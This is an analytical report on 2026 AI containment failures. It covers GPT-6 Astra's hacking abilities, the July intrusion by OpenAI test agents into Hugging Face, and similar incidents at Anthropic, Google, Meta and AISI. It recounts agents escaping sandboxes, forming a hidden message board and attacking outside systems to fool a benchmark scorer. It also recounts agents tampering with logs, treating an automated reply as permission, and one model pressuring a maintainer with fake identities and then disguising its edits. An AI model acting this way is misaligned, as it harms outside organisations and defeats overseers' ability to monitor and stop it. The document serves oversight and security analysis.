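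Models can also distort their own scores. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and a model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have a skill it lacks. Deliberate underperformance is worse for the inability argument because it makes a failed test only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform on purpose without being caught by monitors designed to detect this, at least when testers prompt it to. The card does not report that Astra does so unprompted.

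### Real software and the Critical designation

Tests on real products avoid some of the doubts about artificial networks. OpenAI used several such tests when it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the first time it had given a model this rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

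In the most realistic of these tests, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to compromise the public release. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

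These results are more convincing than Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI suspects that Astra learned about some of those flaws in training, so it also tested the model on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these newer flaws.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found a similar improvement but a clearer limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes its tests against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the hardest category. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results are somewhat at odds with a rating defined by success against hardened systems, but seven challenges is a small sample. A model that could solve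 a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6 per cent of the time.

OpenAI also tested Astra on software similar to some components of its internal systems, including those that run code or control outgoing network traffic. Astra defeated 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol defeated 1. Of the capability results OpenAI has published, this may be the most important for sandboxing. OpenAI does not rely on these components alone; containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines provide further isolation.

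However, if a model is good at attacking all of these layers, their failures would have a common cause. Astra had already beaten a hardened operating system in the expert tests, though not necessarily one that OpenAI uses for isolation. Together, the two experiments make it unsafe to assume that Astra couldn't escape OpenAI's complete sandbox, although neither shows that it could.

A model can get past real defences without a Critical rating. OpenAI states that Astra, the first model it rated Critical, played no part when AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

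### Copying itself elsewhere

An agent that breaks into one system may still be easy to shut down, but one that could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control would be much harder to stop. In 2025 AISI released RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to do this. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, found that models were quickly getting better at these skills. AISI cautions that success in such tests does not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world.

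To replicate itself, a model would have to obtain its weights, find computing power, start the copy and keep it running. If it managed each of these four steps 80 per cent of the time, and the results were independent, it would complete the sequence only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Security staff and cloud providers could also interrupt it between steps. A model's scores on the separate skills therefore tend to be higher than its chance of replicating in a single attempt, although an agent that can retry without anyone noticing is more likely to succeed eventually.

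The 2025 results came before Mythos Preview and Astra, so they cannot support an argument that today's models lack the necessary abilities. Better hacking skills could help a model with some steps, such as reaching protected weights, but would not necessarily help a copy of the model survive a determined effort to remove it.

### Ability and propensity

Testers on the cyber ranges tell the model to attack, so the results measure its ability to defeat prevention. The first factor in the chain depends instead on the model's propensity to attempt harm when nobody has asked it to. AISI published a test of this propensity on 28 September 2026, prompted by real cases in which models had attacked open-source software.

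The researchers gave a model a difficult cybersecurity challenge, told it that earlier attempts had failed, and made it seem that internet access was available by accident. They recorded whether the model attacked targets outside the challenge by planting malicious code in software that others use, which is known as a supply-chain attack. Other AI models simulated every response, so no real system was at risk. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

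GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's system card, released earlier in September, gives a lower figure of 12 per cent (60 of 499 samples) from AISI's testing. The two figures may cover different scenarios or count different actions, so the difference is not evidence of a rise over time.

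These rates still partly reflect ability, because they count completed attacks. If two models each started an attack in 40 per cent of runs, but one finished 73 per cent of its attacks and the other 16 per cent, their rates would differ by about as much as Astra's and Sol's, even though both were equally willing to attack. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models.

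When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, the 60 cases fell to 2 in 500. This suggests that Astra was mostly taking advantage of an ambiguity, though at that rate a thousand runs would still produce about four attacks. Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81 per cent of a subset of runs, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. A careful employee would not take an automatic message as permission to attack another company, even if the message told them to use their best judgement.

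The main objection is that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its environment is simulated, the test is little evidence of how it would behave in a real one. However, OpenAI notes that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds. A model that is willing to attack whenever it believes a target is fake could therefore attack a real one by mistake.

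OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. It gave them very hard tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the July intrusion, with a tempting target nearby they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack that target in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such results come from training against particular failures, which leaves the underlying misalignment in place. It points out that the gap between the models is much smaller in realistic work settings.

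Astra still improved on Sol when OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated more often, but the gap remained when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed it. The critic's explanation fits the much larger drop in the ExploitGym test. AISI's result shows that good behaviour in one hacking scenario may not carry over to another.

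Even a real fall in a model's propensity to misbehave may not lower the risk if its ability to escape rises faster, so a better-behaved model could still need stronger containment than the one it replaces. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol but defeated ten times as many of the sandbox-related targets. If those ratios carried over to attempted escapes, successful escapes would become nearly five times as common (34/73 × 10 ≈ 4.7). This is only an illustration, because the flags mostly concern lesser misconduct.

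## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion is the best-documented containment failure so far. OpenAI has published an account with dates, and Hugging Face has published its own findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. With these records, readers can trace what each safeguard did during the eight weeks between the first warning and the day OpenAI understood what had happened.

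The trouble started in training on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. The agent worked on the task for a long time and tried but failed to get internet access. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking any other agent to supply it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up.

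The table shows what followed, mostly as OpenAI reconstructed it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Gained internet access they should not have had | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | Explored OpenAI's research network, a day after gaining administrator rights over an internal service | Staff investigated an alert and let the run continue |
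| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | After a second alert, staff found the compromise, rebuilt the service and fixed the weaknesses they knew of |
| 7 July | Started new test runs | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI records no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
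| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | After a third alert, OpenAI began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach |

### Which safeguards were off

The agents were taking the ExploitGym hacking evaluation, for which OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. A model that refuses to write an exploit gets the same score as one that can't, so a test with the classifiers on would show little about what the model could do if someone got past them. Developers need to know this to decide how strong the classifiers should be.

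This reasoning applies to the filters but not to everything else that was missing, since a monitor that only reads transcripts does not lower a model's score. OpenAI writes that it had historically focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work and less on research workloads. The lack of such monitoring on ExploitGym therefore looks like a gap in coverage that did not benefit the measurement.

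According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent had clear written instructions to use only one specified vulnerability and was told that it would fail if it used another approach. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt itself. With the filters off and no monitor reading the agents' reasoning, almost all protection had to come from the sandbox and from staff responding to security alerts.

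### Isolation

OpenAI's sandboxes were supposed to separate the agents from the internet, one another and the company's infrastructure. All three boundaries failed. The first two failed at the same shared component, so their failures had a common cause.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July worked against the weaknesses OpenAI knew about, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But agents regained internet access less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. The earliest runs in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied began at around 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI dates the renewed access to 00:06 on 8 July. The repaired boundary may therefore have held for only about three hours after the new tests began.

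One reason is that OpenAI had repaired the service but was still testing the same research model, which it had trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs involved and found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had increased as training went on and had sometimes earned the model a reward. The agents had therefore already learned to look for weaknesses and were likely to find a new one.

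### Detection

OpenAI received three alerts in those eight weeks, all about unusual activity on computers and networks rather than what the models were trying to do. The second arrived after the agents had sent so much traffic that the service crashed. By then they had held administrator rights over the service for nine days, and agents that sent less traffic might have kept those rights for much longer.

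OpenAI records no alert between the restart on 7 July and the third alert on 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. The agents regained internet access about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems, so an alert on that access could have given staff about three days to act. The 30-hour lead in OpenAI's later replay test probably starts from another escape, on the night of 9 July.

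Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort its security data, and several signals taken together exposed the intrusion. It locked the agents out on 13 July, the third day of the attack. Its staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters, which are meant to prevent misuse, blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers.

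The two investigations at OpenAI disagree about whether the agents managed to tamper with the evidence. OpenAI writes that agents tried to manipulate the record of their actions, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their collection, in which the recorded action did not match what the agent had done. The two groups may have meant different logs. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' preparations remained visible, so a monitor reading the whole transcript would still have seen plenty of signs of tampering. The researchers could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

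### Interpreting the alerts

Staff who investigated the 27 June alert correctly traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a hacking test. They saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain their reasoning, but signs of hacking are easy to dismiss when they come from a hacking test. The target should have set this activity apart from the test, because the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems.

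On 5 July, responders found clear evidence that someone had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware at that time of the message board or of the significance of the agents' communication. The company already had the information it needed, but in separate places. Other responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in late May.

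OpenAI still did not suspect its own agents when Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, responders to the third alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Without Hugging Face's evidence, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect its agents to the breach.

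### The decision to stop

OpenAI had at least two good opportunities to prevent the attack by stopping its tests for longer. The first was on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Stopping that run might have led OpenAI to look more closely at what the agents were doing, but it would not have been enough on its own, because later runs could have started the same way.

The second was the restart on 7 July, which is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that something in its research environment had gained administrator rights, and it had spent only about two days on repairs. It then launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. A longer pause might have given the people who knew about the message board time to tell those deciding whether to resume.

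On 19 July the alert was interpreted much better, but the response was slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring, but an agent that did could have disabled detection while breaking through isolation. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI has since adopted, staff would have had to pause the run about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

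All three alerts fell on a weekend, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. The timing may be a coincidence, and OpenAI does not blame staffing, but agents do not slow down at weekends.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including some of the most important coordinators. This was the largest interruption to the attack, and it may not have been caused by a safeguard. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. Activity had already fallen considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

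### Scale and motive

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with stronger safeguards than it had in this test.

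The risks posed by the 1,200 agents were not independent. Before one agent showed that an attack on Hugging Face could work, about 20 per cent of those on the board were taking part in the effort. Participation then rose to more than 90 per cent within hours. One agent coordinated hundreds of assignments, and others volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. An estimate based on how often an agent misbehaves when acting alone would have missed most of this behaviour.

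The apparent motive was to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's internal runs, and the benchmark's creators suspect that some tasks are impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join in when they had a larger reasoning budget.

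OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues say they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

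This account of the motive depends partly on the judgment of an AI analysis agent, which read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. But nothing in the published evidence suggests that the agents wanted to escape OpenAI's control for its own sake.

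The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server", and then noted that Hugging Face was outside that permission. Another concluded that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it, but this was rare. Confusion about the limits of the task therefore can't explain the attack. This is more worrying for a developer than an agent misreading its instructions, because clearer wording alone may not prevent it.

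### The harm

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

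Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the intrusion also affected four other services, which OpenAI did not name at the time. OpenAI reports in its technical account that agents used one outside customer's account to store files and took over another customer's workload on the cloud provider Modal. It found no wider damage to either provider's systems.

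The agents also gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and may have exposed some of its internal systems to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express that this compromise is probably more important than the Hugging Face attack for judging the incident's severity. An agent that controls the developer's infrastructure could interfere with the systems meant to stop it.

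The agents had administrator rights in two companies' systems and could have done much more damage than they did, but most of what they wanted was information about a test. Some agents also showed restraint. One found a credential that could have let it delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines and held back for ethical reasons, although it continued with other parts of the attack. Hugging Face's response also limited the damage. OpenAI's safeguards did little to limit the harm, so the mild outcome is weak evidence that they would contain agents with a more destructive aim.

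### A rare confluence or repeated warnings

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It cites impossible tasks, models trained to persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. It also stresses that the models ran under reduced safeguards, and that its production safeguards would have flagged much of what they did.

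This argument has some merit. The main model was an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy. About a thousand agents also shared an improvised message board, which an ordinary user's coding agent does not have.

But each of these conditions was common inside OpenAI. More than a fifth of the ExploitGym tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, and agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. After OpenAI wiped the first board, agents in the July runs created at least two new ones, apparently independently. On 19 July, a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

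A rare event also becomes likely with enough attempts. Suppose that each agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

*1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86*

or 86 per cent. The other agents then only have to find it. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents, so something that is rare for a single agent could still be expected in a run of that size.

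Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded from OpenAI's own account that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Forlini judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because it never alerted the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI partly accepts the criticism, writing that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

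OpenAI could reasonably argue that the importance of the 27 June alert was clear only in hindsight. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts its staff had investigated and correctly dismissed that month, and a team that stopped every run after an alert might finish very few evaluations. The same argument is much weaker for 7 July, when responders had already confirmed a serious compromise.

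OpenAI's list of conditions helps to explain why the agents attacked, while the critics explain why the attack reached another company. The programmer Willison (2026) adds that the behaviour began while OpenAI was training a new model, which he suspects is the key to what went wrong. That fits OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded some of the behaviour, and it counts against treating the July evaluation as an isolated accident.

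SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly familiar security lessons from the incident, such as isolating anything that executes code and watching credentials closely. It describes only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. If so, developers could prevent many similar failures with existing methods. It would also mean that OpenAI had not fully applied those methods while testing some of the most capable hacking models in the world.

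### What the outside inquiry could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They had unusually good access for outsiders. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, let them question nine researchers in some depth and invited them back twice when they asked for more data. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

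The inquiry was still short and narrow. The three researchers spent six days on site, in visits of two days each. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They read only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the first message board, so they could not check what had happened around the first two alerts. The takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July fell outside the agreed period.

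The agreement also excluded the questions that matter most for judging OpenAI's safeguards, including how effective they were, how far the security compromise extended and whether the planned repairs would work. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical account before publication and were not asked to confirm it. Almost everything publicly known about the alerts, the decision to let the June run continue and the July restart therefore comes from OpenAI itself. Hugging Face's disclosure independently confirms the attack and its rough timing, but it cannot show what OpenAI's staff knew.

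The researchers also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could read what the agents had done but could not rerun the situation with one condition changed, such as giving the agents a possible task instead of an impossible one. Such a rerun would have directly tested the claim that a rare combination of conditions caused the incident. It would also have helped show whether the same model might do something worse in other circumstances, a question that was also outside the researchers' remit.

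OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledge that in some judgement calls during drafting they took into account that the report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In the New York Times report that The Indian Express republished, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". The researchers noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents, but they are not confident they would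 have detected it.

Cotra said that their view of the incident changed substantially over the six days, and that they learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

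## Other containment failures of 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion prompted other organisations to search their own records. By the autumn, they had disclosed cases in which models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had acted against real systems without permission. Most occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The agents mostly didn't need to escape, because someone had left the test environment connected to the internet.

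Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three of the company's four cases. Anthropic added the fourth, from January, in an assessment published on 9 September. AISI's *Incident Report* and a statement from OpenAI (2026) cover those organisations' own cases, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) covers Meta's. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, found no technical report from Google on its case and relied on the company's statements to Reuters and The Guardian.

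| Case (2026) | Safeguards at the time | Who noticed | Delay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Cyber filters off; internet open by mistake | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | About 7 months | Administrator access to an outside system and one person's details |
| April or later: Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Safety training on; filters and usual monitoring off; internet open by mistake | Anthropic's July review | Up to 4 months | Access to several hundred rows of a company's data; some records deleted |
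| April or later: Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Same | A software registry removed the malicious package; Anthropic's July review found the cause | 1 hour for removal; up to 4 months for the cause | Malicious code ran on 15 systems; access to a security company's database |
| April or later: Anthropic, internal research model | Same | Anthropic's July review | Up to 4 months | Break-in at one company's web application |
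| May: Google, Gemini | Supposedly closed network; internet open by mistake | Notification in late July, according to Irregular | 2 to 3 months | Access to three organisations' systems; no damage, in Google's assessment |
| 18 June: Australian Medicare portal | — | — | 84 days until the government received a report | Access to the portal |
| By 29 July: OpenAI | Reduced safeguards; internet open by mistake | Irregular | — | Break-in at one website |
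| 25–28 July: AISI's test of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Sandbox and general security monitoring on; filters off; internet open by design | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | None found |
| By 7 August: Meta | Internet open by mistake | — | — | Break-in at an outside organisation |

### Open networks and a false premise

Anthropic told its models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test environment had a live connection. This fault removed the barrier between the models and other companies' systems. It also weakened a second safeguard, the models' own refusals, because a model that might have refused to attack a real company had a reason to think the company was part of the exercise.

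Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its earlier monitoring work had covered internal coding agents but left out evaluations, especially those in third-party environments. For most evaluations, it ran only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It revised this view in September, after researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during its attack, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic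 concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

The same investigation tested how well a written instruction works as a safeguard. Researchers replayed Mythos 5's attack from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three turns since reading it. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule stated once at the start might have little effect by the end.

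In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of tests, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. As with Astra in AISI's test, this is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 had made the same claim while attacking real systems.

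In the January case, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a more basic fault, this time in Anthropic's test software, kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run and also broke into someone else's system. A working stop command would probably have prevented the harm and taken almost no effort to provide. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that each task can be solved.

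Anthropic also replayed the incidents through its newer safeguards. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, though with the benefit of hindsight, as in OpenAI's replays. The filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks from the July disclosure. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 attack. It accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated, which was also why the model's own restraint had failed.

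AISI had deliberately opened its network so that agents could download tools and work more like human attackers. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's finding that Claude never tried to conceal its actions applies only to the four cases in its own assessment, which did not include AISI's test.

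AISI writes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Nothing in its sandbox failed and no agent tried to break out, but the sandbox protected AISI's own systems, not the people outside it who were at risk.

### One contractor, several developers

All four of Anthropic's cases occurred in evaluations built by Irregular, the company whose tests of GPT-6 Astra were described earlier. OpenAI's website break-in and the Google and Meta cases also occurred during tests with Irregular. This was a common-cause failure, in which a fault at one organisation removed the isolation that four developers relied on.

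Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario and argues that the later disclosures are not materially separate incidents. In that scenario, a fictional company's name matched a real domain, and models from several developers attacked the real site. This explanation fits OpenAI's case and the Opus 4.7 case, but not the rest of Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents came from a different scenario and the January one from another challenge. The open internet connection is a better candidate for the common cause, since the matching name would have done no harm without it.

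Accounts of the open connection also differ. Anthropic calls it a misconfiguration caused by a misunderstanding with its partner, and says neither side knew about it. But a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). If that is right, Irregular could have checked its network against its own design and found nothing wrong. To find the problem, someone would have had to compare the design with what Anthropic was telling its models.

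Sharing a contractor has a less obvious effect on risk than it might seem. Suppose that any contractor has a 10 per cent chance each year of leaving its test network open. If four developers use four separate contractors, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer is affected is

*1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34*

or 34 per cent, and the chance that all four are affected is 1 in 10,000. If they share one contractor, both chances are 10 per cent. A failure somewhere becomes less likely, but a failure everywhere becomes a thousand times more likely. The average number of affected developers is the same.

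One repair by a shared contractor also protects all of its clients. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. The cutoff limits testing, because Irregular considers controlled internet access critical for some realistic tests. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular has given few details of the repairs.

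The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the Anthropic cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. This is a good description of how the models reached the internet but explains less of what they did there, since the internal research model eventually stopped after it identified its target as real, while Opus 4.7 identified a real company and continued.

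### How the cases came to light

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its logs for up to four months. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but this did not alert Anthropic.

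The first review covered only transcripts in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. AI agents searched for these transcripts but missed a set that included the January case. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling material for METR's independent investigation, so the investigation improved the record before METR reported any findings.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them that showed signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the search would catch nearly every such incident. A search that caught only half of them would still find all four known ones about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like, which may have made them easier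 to find.

AISI was much faster because its general security monitoring raised an alert. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself and is now adding one that can block actions as they happen.

Developers can take much longer to disclose an incident than to discover it. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited weeks to reveal that a group of its agents had taken over the site as a message board. The Next Web mentions researchers' claim that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other sites that the company had not disclosed. Google initially made no public disclosure because it judged the affected companies had suffered no damage. The public list of cases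 therefore depends partly on which developers search their records and what they choose to publish, so a developer with no known incidents may have looked less carefully.

### What the incident rates measure

Anthropic's July disclosure puts the number of runs it reviewed at 141,006, so its three incidents amount to about 2 per 100,000 runs (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 6). Those incidents involved six runs, or about 4 per 100,000, which is the figure comparable with AISI's. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 4 to 14 per cent). This is more than 1,900 times Anthropic's per-run rate.

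The two organisations counted different things, so AISI's containment was not necessarily 1,900 times worse. Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Anthropic's total includes every run it identified in which Claude could have reached the internet. AISI's runs all used one hard challenge with the internet deliberately open, and in some of them a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules.

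The overall rate of 8 per cent also depends heavily on how often AISI chose to run Mythos 5. That model accounted for nine of AISI's ten cases, in 43 runs, a rate of 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol had one case in 35 runs, or 3 per cent, and the other five models had none in 44.

Both intervals assume that the runs were independent, but in AISI's test they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left behind. The uncertainty in AISI's result is therefore greater than its interval indicates.

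Anthropic's rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than 1 per 100 million, about 2,500 times lower than the July figure, although the models and safeguards are the same. Fewer than 2 per cent of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, so most of the additional runs gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone. Irregular instead reports the rate per "advanced simulation", at fewer than 1 in 10,000.

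Neither rate estimates the risk of catastrophe, because there is no precedent to show how often such an incident becomes vastly worse. Even if each of the 141,006 runs had been a fair test of catastrophic risk, seeing no catastrophe would only rule out rates above about 2 per 100,000 runs with 95 per cent confidence. That limit is far too high to be reassuring, because a developer that ran agents ten million times at that rate would expect about 200 catastrophes.

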